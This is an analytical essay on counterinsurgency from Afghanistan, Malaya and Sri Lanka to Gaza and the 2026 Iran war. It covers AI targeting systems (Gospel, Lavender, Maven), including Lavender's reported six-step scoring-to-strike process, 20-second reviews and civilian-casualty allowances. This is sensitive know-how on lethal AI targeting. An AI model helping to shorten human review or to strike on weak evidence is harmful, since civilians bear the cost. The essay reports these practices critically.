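| 29 February 2020 | The United States agrees to withdraw all troops within 14 months. The Taliban promise to stop al-Qaeda from threatening the United States and its allies from Afghanistan, and to start talks with Kabul. |
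| March to September 2020 | Kabul reluctantly frees about 5,000 Taliban prisoners. The talks start six months late. |
| January 2021 | About 2,500 American troops remain. |
| 14 April 2021 | Biden announces that all of them will leave by 11 September. |
| May to July 2021 | The Taliban take about half the country's districts, many without a fight. The Americans leave Bagram, their main air base. |
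| 6 August 2021 | Zaranj becomes the first provincial capital to fall. |
| 12 to 14 August 2021 | Herat, Kandahar and Mazar-i-Sharif fall. |
| 15 August 2021 | Ghani flees by helicopter. The Taliban enter Kabul without firing a shot. |
| 30 August 2021 | The last American troops leave after an airlift of more than 120,000 people, during which a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and more than 170 Afghans. |

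The Doha agreement gave the Taliban most of what they wanted before they had settled anything with Kabul. Once they knew the Americans were leaving, they had little reason to compromise. Ghani also had little reason to compromise, because he and his ministers did not believe the Americans would leave. According to SIGAR, his government had made no serious plan to fight without American help.

The army depended heavily on that help. American officers had modelled the army on their own, with aircraft and complex supply systems that foreign contractors kept running. When the contractors left, the army could no longer keep many of its aircraft flying, and soldiers at remote posts ran short of food and ammunition.

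The Afghan force was also much smaller than its official size. In July 2021 Biden said that 300,000 well-equipped Afghans faced about 75,000 Taliban. Khalid Payenda, the former acting finance minister, later said the true number was 40,000 to 50,000 at most and the rest were "ghosts", like those on the South Vietnamese and Iraqi payrolls. His estimate may be too low, but the official figures were plainly wrong. On 14 August, when the government had already lost most of the country, the payroll still listed 112,924 police officers, with 93.5 percent of them recorded as present for duty.

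Taliban commanders offered soldiers safe passage, and sometimes money, if they gave up their posts. Each surrender made the next more likely, because soldiers did not want to die for a government that was about to fall. Even a garrison willing to fight if its neighbours did had good reason to surrender once it expected them to give up. This helps explain why a force that had kept fighting while losing thousands of men a year collapsed in a few weeks.

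Mohammad Najibullah's Soviet-backed government did better than Ghani's, surviving for three years after Soviet troops left in February 1989. His enemies were more divided than the Taliban, and his government fell only after Moscow stopped sending money, food, fuel and weapons. Ghani still had American money when he fled, but his soldiers no longer believed that the government would last.

### Could a small force have held on?

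General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, told Congress in September 2021 that he had recommended keeping 2,500 troops in Afghanistan. Several former officials told SIGAR that the United States should have stayed. James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, favoured a slow reduction over a generation. Andrew Natsios, who had run USAID, thought a small force could have stayed indefinitely, as American forces have in Japan and South Korea. Neumann said the United States had run out of political will rather than been beaten.

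There is a good case for this view. The Taliban did not capture and hold any provincial capital while American aircraft were supporting the Afghan army, although they briefly took Kunduz in 2015. A few thousand troops would have kept the contractors in place and reassured Afghan soldiers that the government was not about to fall. Michael Cohen of Tufts University argues that the speed of the collapse proves that staying longer would have made no difference, but it could equally show how much difference the Americans had been making.

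Others think a small force would only have postponed the defeat. Malkasian told SIGAR he saw very little evidence that the Afghan forces would have succeeded if the Americans had stayed, and that the Taliban would never have accepted a longer occupation. If Biden had kept 2,500 troops past the deadline, the Taliban would probably have started attacking them again, and he might have had to send more. The comparison with South Korea is also weak, because American troops there deter an invasion by another state, whereas in Afghanistan they would have been defending a government that was losing control of the countryside.

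A small force could probably have held Kabul and the other large cities for some years at a cost the United States could afford. Thousands of Afghan soldiers would still have died each year, and nothing in the previous six years suggested that their government would learn to survive alone. The value of staying depends on whether the aim was to keep the Taliban out of the capital or to build a state that could last. In August 2026 the Afghanistan War Commission was still waiting for the memos containing the military advice of McKenzie and General Austin Miller, the last American commander in Kabul.

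## Malaya and Sri Lanka: wars the stronger side won

The American wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan had several problems in common, including corrupt allies, nonexistent soldiers on the payroll and enemies who could retreat across a border. Studying only defeats cannot show whether these problems caused them, because the same problems may be just as common in victories. Corruption in nine out of ten lost wars, for example, would explain little if the local government was also corrupt in nine out of ten wars that the stronger side won. Britain's war in Malaya from 1948 to 1960 and the Sri Lankan government's last campaign against the Tamil Tigers from 2006 to 2009 provide a check. Two victories cannot prove what wins wars, but they can show that something the losers lacked isn't necessary, if the winners lacked it too.

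### An insurgency drawn from one minority

Malaya was a British colony of about 5 million people, of whom 49 percent were Malay, 38 percent Chinese and 12 percent Indian. The Malayan Communist Party had fought the Japanese occupation during the Second World War, and in 1948 its fighters took up arms again to expel the British. According to ehm.my's *The Emergency 1948–1960*, more than 90 percent of the insurgents and their supporters were Chinese. Many Malays feared Chinese economic power and remembered the violence between the two communities in 1945 and 1946, so the party had little hope of recruiting from the country's largest group.

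At the peak of the war, up to 40,000 soldiers and 67,000 police faced 7,000 to 8,000 insurgents, a ratio of at least 13 to 1. Another 250,000 people served in a part-time Home Guard. The insurgents had no foreign supplier. Malaya's only land border was with Thailand, and although remnants of the party survived there until 1989, they were too far from most Malayans to threaten the government.

Britain also had more at stake than most colonial powers. Malaya's tin and rubber earned up to a third of the dollar income of the sterling area, the group of countries that kept their trade balances in London. When the Korean War raised the prices of both in 1950, the colony's revenues nearly doubled, and the extra money helped pay for the campaign.

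### Resettlement, food control and informers

The British began badly. Soldiers who could not tell insurgents from villagers swept through rural areas and shot at people who ran. In December 1948 a patrol of Scots Guards killed 24 unarmed villagers near Batang Kali. In 1949 the authorities began detaining whole villages, and during the war they deported more than 30,000 people, nearly all of them Chinese.

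In 1950 Lieutenant-General Harold Briggs, the new director of operations, set out to cut the insurgents off from the people who fed them. Most of these were squatters, poor Chinese who lived at the edge of the jungle without title to their land. His plan had four parts:

1. Soldiers surrounded a squatter settlement at dawn, burned the huts and moved everyone to a fenced and guarded site, later called a New Village.
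2. Guards searched people at the gates for food, money and medicine. In some areas shops could sell rice only when it was already cooked, because cooked rice spoils quickly in the heat and nobody could store it for the insurgents.
3. Hungry insurgents had to approach the villages or their helpers, which made their movements easier to predict and ambush.
4. Special Branch, the police intelligence service, persuaded some of those who surrendered to help find their former comrades.

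By 1954 the government had moved more than 560,000 people into New Villages and gathered a similar number of mine and plantation workers into guarded housing. When the communists tried to restore their supply lines by coercing the villagers, they isolated themselves further (U.S. Department of Defense, 2025).

Special Branch had few Chinese speakers in 1948 and took several years to become effective. Arditti (2015), in *‘Our Achilles’ Heel’*, argues that it was only one part of an intelligence system more complicated than most accounts describe. From 1953 the British concentrated on one area at a time. They first gathered intelligence, then arrested the insurgents' helpers and tightened food controls, and finally sent in large forces as the insurgents came out of the jungle to eat. By early 1955 they had destroyed most of the party's committees in the central state of Pahang.

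British analysts found that the insurgents were losing people faster than they could recruit, the crossover point that Westmoreland had hoped to reach in Vietnam. Hanoi could draw on a whole country to replace its losses, but the Malayan communists depended mainly on part of one minority, and the British had put much of that group in fenced settlements.

Historians disagree about when the war turned. Karl Hack argues that forced resettlement under Briggs had decisively weakened the insurgency by the summer of 1952. In October 1951 the party's leaders ordered their followers to use less violence and do more political work, a change Hack attributes largely to resettlement. Others credit General Gerald Templer, who took over in February 1952, retrained the police and improved conditions in the villages. *Debating the Malayan Emergency* (2025) points out that Hack's evidence comes largely from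 senior officials who wanted to reassure London. Local records and interviews describe settlements without proper fences or lighting in 1951, guarded by men who sometimes had only batons. Incidents fell sharply during 1952, which fits both accounts. Resettlement was probably necessary for the victory, but it may not have worked until the villages were secure and fit to live in.

### Independence on a fixed date

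Britain had begun planning for Malayan self-government in 1942, so independence was not a concession to the insurgents. Violence slowed the plans at first, but the pace then depended mainly on whether Malay and Chinese politicians could work together. Their Alliance won almost every seat in the first federal election in 1955, and early the next year Britain agreed to independence by August 1957.

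The date for independence took away the communists' most popular cause. At peace talks in December 1955, their leader, Chin Peng, said that his forces would stop fighting if the elected government gained control of defence and internal security. The talks failed because the government would not legalise his party. But he could no longer claim that only armed struggle would make the British leave, and surrenders rose sharply from 1957.

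The promise helps explain why the victory lasted, but not how the war turned, since the monthly average of incidents had already fallen from 507 in 1951 to 89 in 1954. Britain was fighting over who would govern Malaya after it left, not to keep the country, as France tried to do in Algeria. It handed power to politicians who had won an election and had their own reasons to fight the communists, an advantage the Americans lacked in Saigon and Kabul. The settlement gave Malays special rights and did not end the tension between Malays and Chinese. In 1969, riots in Kuala Lumpur killed nearly 200 people by the official count.

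### Sri Lanka's last campaign

The Tamil Tigers had fought since 1983 for a separate state for Sri Lanka's Tamil minority in the north and east of the island. Most Sri Lankans are Sinhalese, and the government saw the Tigers as a threat to the country's survival. The stakes had been high for both sides for more than two decades, during which several government offensives failed. Unequal stakes therefore cannot fully explain either those failures or the government's final victory.

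Other conditions had changed by the time full-scale fighting resumed in 2006. The Tigers' eastern commander, known as Colonel Karuna, had broken away in 2004 with several thousand fighters and later sided with the government. His departure weakened the Tigers in the east and gave the government an ally who knew how they worked. Western governments had banned the Tigers, which made it harder for them to raise money abroad. President Mahinda Rajapaksa, elected in 2005, greatly expanded the army and was willing to ignore foreign demands for a ceasefire. China and Pakistan sold his government weapons.

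The navy cut off the Tigers' supplies. The Tigers kept weapons on large ships far out at sea and brought them ashore in smaller boats. By October 2007 the navy had sunk about eight of these ships, some of them more than 1,000 nautical miles from Sri Lanka, reportedly with the help of American intelligence. Unlike trucks on the Ho Chi Minh trail, the ships had no cover, and the Tigers could not easily replace them. The navy also built hundreds of small, fast boats to counter the Tigers' own.

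The Tigers also fought in a way that suited their enemy. They governed territory, with courts and police, and defended it from trenches and earthworks as a regular army would. This had worked against a weaker army in the 1990s, but it now gave the government's artillery and aircraft fixed targets, while small teams of government infantry moved behind the Tigers' lines. The army took the east in 2007 and the Tigers' capital, Kilinochchi, in January 2009. In May it killed their leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran, and destroyed his remaining forces.

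The Sri Lankan government said that 6,261 of its soldiers had died since August 2006. For a country of about 20 million people, that is comparable to the United States losing some 95,000 soldiers in less than three years.

Connor (2024), in *Is Counterinsurgency Politically Possible?*, calls Sri Lanka one of the few prominent victories won by force alone, and attributes it partly to the Tigers' mistakes. They did not coordinate their political and military wings or combine regular and guerrilla fighting well, and they turned India against them. India had trained Tamil militants in the 1980s, but in 1991 a Tiger suicide bomber killed former Indian prime minister Rajiv Gandhi. "Force alone" leaves out the government's alliance with Karuna, a former Tiger commander whom it later made a minister.

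### The civilian deaths

As the Tigers retreated towards the coast, they forced about 330,000 civilians to go with them and shot some of those who tried to leave. The army declared "no-fire zones" for civilians. In 2011, a panel of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General reported that government forces had shelled those zones on a large scale, along with hospitals, and that this shelling had caused most of the civilian deaths in the last months of the war. The panel had no reliable count but thought as many as 40,000 civilians might have died. UN staff in the country had recorded 7,721 deaths by 13 May 2009, which the panel considered too low.

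The government rejected the report as biased and unfounded. During the fighting it had described the campaign as a humanitarian rescue with a policy of zero civilian casualties. Later in 2011 its defence ministry acknowledged that some civilian deaths had been unavoidable. In 2012 an official survey put deaths in the final phase at about 9,000, without separating civilians from Tigers.

The army never solved the identification problem in these months, but it could win anyway because the Tigers were trapped. Survivors who turned against the government had no safe territory where they could join an insurgency and no organisation to arm them.

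The victory kept Sri Lanka one state, and no Tamil insurgency has returned since 2009, but it did not settle how Tamils would be governed. The army held nearly 300,000 survivors in closed camps for months and kept much private land in the north for years. In 2013 the main Tamil party, which wanted self-government within Sri Lanka, won 30 of the 38 seats on the northern provincial council. The council's term ended in 2018, and the government did not hold a new election in the years that followed. In Sullivan's terms, force was enough to destroy the Tigers, but a political settlement still depends on Tamils' agreement.

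### Reform or coercion

American counterinsurgency doctrine, which drew heavily on Malaya, holds that a government wins by treating people well and fixing their grievances, so that they accept its authority and inform on the insurgents. Hazelton, in *The Hearts and Minds Fallacy* (2017), argues that the successes did not happen this way. She thinks a government must win over rival elites, such as warlords and traditional rulers, who can supply fighters and information. It must also control civilians by force so that insurgents cannot get food and recruits, and attack the insurgents until they are unable or unwilling to fight.

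British records support much of this for Malaya. Officials complained throughout the war that the public was indifferent, and in 1957 they still found considerable discontent in the New Villages. The director of operations wrote in 1956, "In spite of the sullenly hostile population, we are making very good military progress." In 1948 the British had also dropped a plan for equal citizenship, to satisfy the Malay sultans and their supporters.

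But in accommodating one elite, that bargain strengthened the communists' grievance, and the loss of equal citizenship helped persuade them to revolt. Hazelton dates the insurgents' defeat to 1949, before they killed the British high commissioner and before incidents peaked in 1951. Fitzsimmons (2018), in *Response to Article Review 87*, calls this date inaccurate, along with her claim that Britain made no reforms. In 1952 the government extended citizenship to most people born in Malaya who had a parent born there, and by 1954 almost a third of New Villages had local authorities that could raise their own taxes. Hazelton counts a change as a reform only if it takes power from elites and benefits everyone, which is a very high standard. Fitzsimmons thinks Malaya had so many favourable conditions that nobody can isolate the effect of any one of them.

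Hazelton's other cases give her theory more support. In Dhofar, a region of Oman, the sultan resisted reform but offered an amnesty, and former rebels formed militias that fought for him. By the end of the war in 1975, barriers and clearing operations had cut off the insurgents in the west from at least 85 percent of civilians. El Salvador's government attacked civilians but did not win over rivals or cut the insurgents off from their supporters, and its war ended in a negotiated peace. *Bullets Not Ballots* (Hazelton 2021) extends the argument to Greece and the Philippines.

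However, the government survived in all five cases. Studying only victories creates the same problem as studying only defeats, because many governments that lost used just as much force. Connor notes that Soviet massacres in Afghanistan did not produce a victory, and that after years of repression by Sudan's government, 99 percent of South Sudanese voters chose independence. Hazelton also leaves out ethnic wars, so her article does not directly cover Sri Lanka, although Karuna's defection fits her argument.

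### RAND's comparison of wins and losses

Testing either theory requires both wars the stronger side won and wars it lost. RAND's *Paths to Victory* (2013) covers 71 insurgencies that began and ended after the Second World War. The researchers wrote a case study of each, recorded which practices the government had used, and compared wins with losses to test 24 ideas about counterinsurgency. They based their main results on 59 cases, leaving out those with unclear outcomes and those in which they thought the government was fighting against the tide of history, as in the last colonial wars.

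The study classed a campaign as "iron fist" if the government concentrated overwhelmingly on eliminating insurgents. In the other campaigns, the government also addressed people's motives for joining or supporting the insurgency. Governments won 32 percent of the iron fist campaigns and 73 percent of the others.

This large gap does not prove that adding reforms to an iron fist campaign would more than double its chances. A government that can carry out reforms is probably more competent in other ways, and may face insurgents whose demands are easier to meet. The researchers also knew who had won when they judged what each government had done. Hazelton criticises RAND's earlier study of 30 insurgencies for relying on published accounts that play down the winners' brutality, which could make some harsh campaigns look milder than they were.

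Some of RAND's findings are closer to Hazelton's view. *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* (The Strategist, 2013), by the RAND study's lead author, Christopher Paul, identifies three factors present in every government win: the government was committed to winning, it adapted, and it reduced the insurgents' tangible support, meaning recruits, weapons, money and food. Tangible support is different from sympathy, since the Malayan communists still had sympathisers when they ran out of rice and the Tigers still had donors abroad when they ran out of ships.

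Paul also reports that no government won without first becoming strong enough to force the insurgents to fight as guerrillas. Battlefield superiority therefore seems necessary. But American forces had it in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan too, so it cannot explain why those wars turned out differently from Malaya.

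## Gaza since 2023: AI-assisted targeting against an insurgent government

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that had ruled the Gaza Strip since 2007, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 250 hostages. Israel's government set out to destroy Hamas's military and governing power and to free the hostages. Its army could destroy much of Hamas's arsenal by force alone. But hostages it could not find would return only if their captors released them, and ending Hamas's rule permanently required someone else to govern Gaza's two million people.

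Hamas was both an insurgent group and a government. Like the Tamil Tigers, it held territory, ran courts and police, and had no neighbouring country to retreat to. Its sanctuary was hundreds of kilometres of tunnels. Israel and Hamas both saw the war as vital, so Mack's argument about unequal stakes applies less here than in Vietnam or Afghanistan.

### The Gospel and the supply of targets

In earlier wars in Gaza, the Israeli air force ran out of targets. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation by +972 Magazine, an Israeli outlet critical of the war, cites intelligence officers who said that nothing of military value remained on the target list after ten days in 2021 and three weeks in 2014. In 2019 the army created a targets division with hundreds of staff to find targets faster using AI. Its system, the Gospel, searches surveillance data and recommends buildings to attack, and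 an analyst checks each recommendation before a strike. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system found 100 in a day.

The army acknowledges using the Gospel. It says the system finds enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The strike counts in the table come from +972 Magazine. The death counts are approximate UN and Palestinian figures that include fighters and people killed in ground combat.

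| Campaign | Targets struck | Targets a day | Palestinians killed | Deaths per 100 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 (22 days) | 3,400 | 155 | 1,400 | 41 |
| 2012 (8 days) | 1,500 | 188 | 170 | 11 |
| 2014 (51 days) | 5,266–6,231 | 103–122 | 2,250 | 36–43 |
| 2021 (11 days) | 1,500 | 136 | 260 | 17 |
| 2023 (first 35 days) | 15,000 | 429 | 11,000 | 73 |

In 2023 the Israeli army struck targets about three times as fast as in 2021, and the average strike was more than four times as deadly. AI probably does not explain why the strikes were deadlier, because the army was already using it to find targets in 2021. But the army's rules had changed. Until 2023 it attacked what it called "power targets", mostly tower blocks and public buildings, only after the residents had left. In the first five days of the new war, such buildings made up half of the 2,687 targets, and +972 Magazine found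 cases in which the army gave no warning. Officers said these strikes were meant to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. One who had tracked Hamas during the 2021 war said this had not worked then, because Hamas cared little about the buildings.

### Lavender

A second system, Lavender, rates people rather than buildings. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They described a process with six steps:

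1. The army gave the software data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and the software learned what they had in common.
2. It looked for the same traits in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100.
3. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.
4. An officer reviewed the name, in some cases for about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.
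5. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the man's phone and alerted the army when he entered his family's home.
6. Aircraft bombed the house, often at night and with unguided bombs if the man was of low rank.

At its peak, the system flagged 37,000 people. The army approved general use of the list about two weeks into the war, after analysts checked several hundred names by hand and found that 90 percent belonged to Hamas. A 10 percent error rate would mean that 3,700 people were wrongly flagged. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. Abraham's sources also said that the army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter in the first weeks, and more than 100 for some senior commanders.

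The true error rate may have been higher. On days when they ran short of targets, officers lowered the threshold, which would have flagged more civilians because fighters were a small minority of the population. It was also unclear who counted as a member of Hamas, which employed police officers, civil defence workers and clerks. One source said the training data had included employees of its internal security ministry. With better data, an analyst could identify who worked for Hamas, but the army would still have to decide which employees to treat as fighters.

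The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies much of this account. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that it uses no AI system to predict whether someone is a terrorist, that analysts must examine every target independently, and that commanders weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

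Part of this denial is hard to reconcile with what the army's own officers have said. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a lecture from February 2023 in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the army had first used in 2021. The organisation believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The lecturer also said people made the final decisions. It therefore seems very likely that a scoring system existed, but the claims about 20-second reviews and civilian quotas rest mainly on anonymous officers. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Noah Sylvia says outsiders cannot fully verify these claims without access to the systems. But he thinks the number of strikes makes it unlikely that analysts thoroughly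 examined each target.

### What the campaign achieved

Israel killed most of the commanders who had planned the October 2023 attack, including Mohammed Deif, the head of Hamas's military wing. It destroyed most of Hamas's rockets, and fire into Israel fell from thousands of rockets on the first day to occasional launches by 2025. Fewer than 500 Israeli soldiers died in the ground offensive before a ceasefire took effect on 10 October 2025.

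AI-assisted targeting explains only part of Israel's battlefield success. Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's leader, died in October 2024 after an Israeli patrol came across him by chance. Hamas's tunnels were difficult to destroy from the air, and Defence Minister Israel Katz said after the ceasefire that about 60 percent of them remained.

Most of the hostages who survived came home through negotiation. Soldiers rescued eight alive, while truces and exchanges freed more than 150. In December 2023, Israeli troops shot dead three hostages who had escaped and were carrying a white flag. Israeli leaders plausibly argue that military pressure made Hamas negotiate, but Hamas released the last living hostages in return for about 2,000 prisoners and an end to the offensive.

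By December 2026 Hamas controlled only about 30 percent of Gaza's territory, according to The Times of Israel's *Board of Peace hails Gaza ‘turning point’*, but most of the population lived there. The newspaper reported that Hamas had been restoring its rule over them and refilling its ranks since the ceasefire.

### Why the disarmament plan stalled

The ceasefire was the first phase of a 20-point plan by President Donald Trump. In the second phase, Hamas was to disarm, a committee of Palestinian technocrats would govern Gaza, and an international force would help keep order as Israel withdrew. Trump set up an international Board of Peace to oversee the work. On 30 July 2026 the Board published a 15-point roadmap, which Hamas had accepted, but Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu rejected it ten days later.

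Israel objects mainly to the order of events in the roadmap. According to JNS's *Inside the growing rift between Israel and Trump’s Board of Peace*, Hamas would start giving up heavy weapons only after the committee and the international force had entered Gaza, and Israeli troops would withdraw in stages as Hamas disarmed. The weapons would go to the committee rather than to Israel. Israel fears losing its military leverage while Hamas can still fight, and doubts that Hamas means to disarm at all. Weeks before the roadmap came out, Halabi and Eichner (2026) reported in *Hamas refuses to include tunnels in proposed Gaza disarmament framework* that Hamas would not let any disarmament plan cover its tunnels.

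Hamas says it stands by the roadmap and that Israel is breaking its promises. According to Yeni Şafak's *Hamas says Israel's ISF approval must not distract from ceasefire*, the group's spokesman called on Israel to observe a genuine ceasefire, lift the blockade and let the committee in. TRT Haber's *Hamas* reported that Gaza's Health Ministry had counted 1,720 people killed by Israeli attacks between the ceasefire and late November 2026. A senior adviser to the Board also accused Israel of not honouring its commitments, although the Board's November report to the UN cited continued Hamas military activity as well.

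Each side has good reason to want the other to move first. If Hamas gave up its weapons, it could do little to make Israel leave, and if Israel left first, it might have to invade again to disarm Hamas. Nobody has tested Hamas's promise, because Israel has refused to admit the committee. But on 30 November a Hamas leader, Khalil al-Hayya, pledged to continue "the project of jihad", which gives Israelis grounds to expect Hamas to break its promise.

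An election on 27 October left Netanyahu heading a caretaker government, and American pressure on him increased. On 29 November his security cabinet approved a pilot deployment of the international force. The Foreign Ministry gave the force "one defined mission: disarming Hamas," according to Yeni Şafak's *Israel approves trial deployment of International Stabilization Force in Gaza*, but Israel still barred the committee. The Israeli analyst Kobi Michael told JNS that he knew of no country willing to fight Hamas to disarm it. As of 4 December 2026, disarmament still depended on Hamas's consent, even though Israel could strike anywhere in Gaza.

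### Civilian deaths and Israel's standing

By late November 2026 the war had killed more than 74,000 Palestinians, including fighters. The civilian share is disputed. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May 2025, when the overall toll was about 53,000. Fighters would then make up 17 percent of the dead. The real share was probably higher, since the army could not name every fighter it killed. The army has publicly claimed to have killed more than twice as many fighters as the database listed.

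In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. In September 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel was committing genocide, which Israel denies. Britain, France, Canada and Australia recognised a Palestinian state the same month. These reactions did not stop the war, but they left Israel more dependent on the United States. The Times of Israel argues that Israel had to let the Board's plan go ahead partly because it could not risk a fight with the White House.

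### Unfinished victory or missing plan

Some Israelis believe the army was winning and that politicians and diplomats stopped it too soon. The ceasefire halted an offensive into Gaza City, and in late November 2026 Katz threatened to resume the offensive if Hamas did not disarm. Hamas gave up all its living hostages and agreed on paper to hand over its weapons only after two years of heavy losses, so force had some effect.

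But in January 2025 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that Hamas had recruited almost as many fighters as it had lost. The Israeli army also had to retake the same places. It fought in Jabalia, in northern Gaza, in late 2023 and returned in May and October 2024 because Hamas came back each time the troops left.

Critics inside Israel's security establishment blamed Hamas's survival on the lack of a plan for who would govern Gaza. In May 2024 Gallant complained publicly that the cabinet had refused to discuss an alternative to Hamas. A month later the army's chief spokesman said Hamas would remain unless the government found one. Netanyahu ruled out the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank. By late 2026 Israel still had no plan of its own to end Hamas's rule.

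The critics' explanation fits the evidence better, though a plan alone would not have been enough. While Hamas was still armed, it could intimidate or kill members of any new administration, which would therefore have needed military protection. AI-assisted targeting may have made the political failure easier to ignore, though it did not cause the failure. An officer in the targets division told +972 Magazine that his superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. American commanders in Vietnam similarly counted bodies, which measured the army's effort but not whether it was winning.

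### Will Western armies copy the method?

In *Will Israel's Algorithmic Counter-Insurgency Proliferate to the West?* (War on the Rocks, 2025), Muhanad Seloom calls Israel's approach "algorithmic counter-insurgency" and expects it to spread through arms exports, shared intelligence and the demand for faster decisions. American forces already use the AI-based Maven Smart System to help find and select targets.

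Seloom accepts that there is a case for such tools. Software does not get tired or angry, and Israel's earlier wars in Gaza also killed many civilians. With strict rules and sound data, it might make fewer mistakes than people. He sees three dangers in how Israel used it: reviews become too short to catch errors, long target lists make weak evidence seem normal, and a wartime bureaucracy has few ways to correct a biased model. He wants export controls, and records that let investigators reconstruct why the army chose each target.

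Sylvia holds commanders responsible for using AI to expand and speed up targeting when they could have used it to refine their choice of targets. A high threshold and a proper review would produce fewer targets but also fewer civilian deaths. American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan also required higher approval for strikes expected to kill more than a set number of civilians, but their limits were far lower than those reported in Gaza. A Western army could therefore adopt the software without Israel's rules, although a government under pressure could later relax its own rules.

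Western armies would also struggle to collect the same data. Israel had watched Gaza for decades, and the territory is small, crowded and without air defences. According to Sylvia, the resulting intelligence was nearly as complete as is possible in a modern war. An expeditionary force in a country the size of Afghanistan would know much less about the population, so its scores would be less reliable.

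## The Iran war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Although this is a war between states rather than a counterinsurgency, it resembles the earlier wars because Iran is far weaker than its enemies and has fought much as guerrillas do. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that in 2024 the United States spent about $1 trillion on its military and Iran about $8 billion. Iran has dispersed its missiles, relied on mines and cheap drones, and tried to outlast its enemies. American forces used AI to find and rank targets on a larger scale than they ever had before.

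### Aims that changed

In a video released as the bombing began, President Trump said he would destroy Iran's missiles and the industry that makes them, sink its navy, stop it from supporting armed groups abroad and keep it from getting a nuclear weapon. He also told Iranians to take over their government once the bombing was over. Prime Minister Netanyahu said Israel was removing an existential threat and creating the conditions for Iranians to free themselves from their rulers.

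Trump's demands then rose and fell. On 6 March he said he would accept only unconditional surrender, and three days later he called the war "very complete, pretty much". In late March his government offered Iran sanctions relief if it ended its nuclear programme, limited its missiles, cut its support for armed groups and reopened the Strait of Hormuz. Iran had closed the strait, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war, in response to the attack, so the United States was now fighting partly to undo a result of the war.

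The military had fewer aims than the president. Admiral Brad Cooper heads Central Command (CENTCOM), the American headquarters for the Middle East. He told the Senate in May that his mission had been to wreck Iran's missile, drone and naval forces, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. American forces could pursue those aims without Iran's agreement, but a lasting end to the nuclear programme would probably require Iran to admit inspectors and give up its enriched uranium. CENTCOM could therefore complete its mission even if the president did not achieve his aims.

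### From sensor to strike

The Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, grew out of a Pentagon project begun in 2017 to search drone video automatically. It now covers most of the work between detecting something and attacking it:

1. Satellites, drones, radar and intercepted communications supply data. The system combines these with databases of sites that analysts recorded earlier.
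2. Software picks out possible targets and places them on a shared map.
3. The system ranks the targets by priority.
4. It helps officers choose a weapon for each one.
5. Officers review the recommendation, and if they approve it, they send the order to an aircraft, ship or missile unit.
6. Analysts use new images to judge the damage and decide whether to strike again.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and choose weapons. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* adds that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked inside Maven as an extra layer of reasoning. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that CENTCOM used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Hours before the war,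 Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic, but the Pentagon needed months to remove it from its systems. Nobody outside the military knows how much Claude's answers influenced the choice of targets.

Cooper said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. The Washington Institute also reported that, according to the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, warnings about Iranian threats used to take 20 or 30 minutes to reach a cockpit but took two or three seconds with AI.

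American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Times of Israel's *CENTCOM chief* gives a total of 5,500 by about 11 March, or roughly 460 a day. The total reached about 13,000 after a month according to Newsweek, or after 38 days according to the Washington Institute. If the 38-day figure is right, the pace fell to under 300 a day after 11 March.

Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, calculates that at 500 targets a day, each would get just under three minutes of attention. That assumes one team working around the clock. CENTCOM had many teams, so officers could have spent much longer on each target. But an Air Force initiative called Dragon aims for 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, even 100 teams working in parallel would have only six minutes per target.

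### The killing of Khamenei and the Minab school

The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other officials. His son Mojtaba succeeded him on 8 March. The government had killed thousands of protesters in January, so Trump and Netanyahu had some reason to think that many Iranians wanted it gone, but no uprising followed. Sullivan found a high success rate for regime change when ground forces carried it out, and neither the United States nor Israel sent an army to Tehran. Iranians who hated the government had no force of their own that could take power from it.

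On the same day, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Estimates of the death toll range from 150 to more than 170, and most of the dead were children. The school stood next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that protects the Iranian regime. According to Arquilla, the targeting data predated the school, which had opened about ten years earlier, and nobody checked the data against recent satellite images.

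Writing in the Los Angeles Times, retired naval officer Jon Duffy summarises other press reports on the strike. A preliminary military investigation reportedly found that planners had relied on outdated data. CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in the database in their rush to produce targets. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

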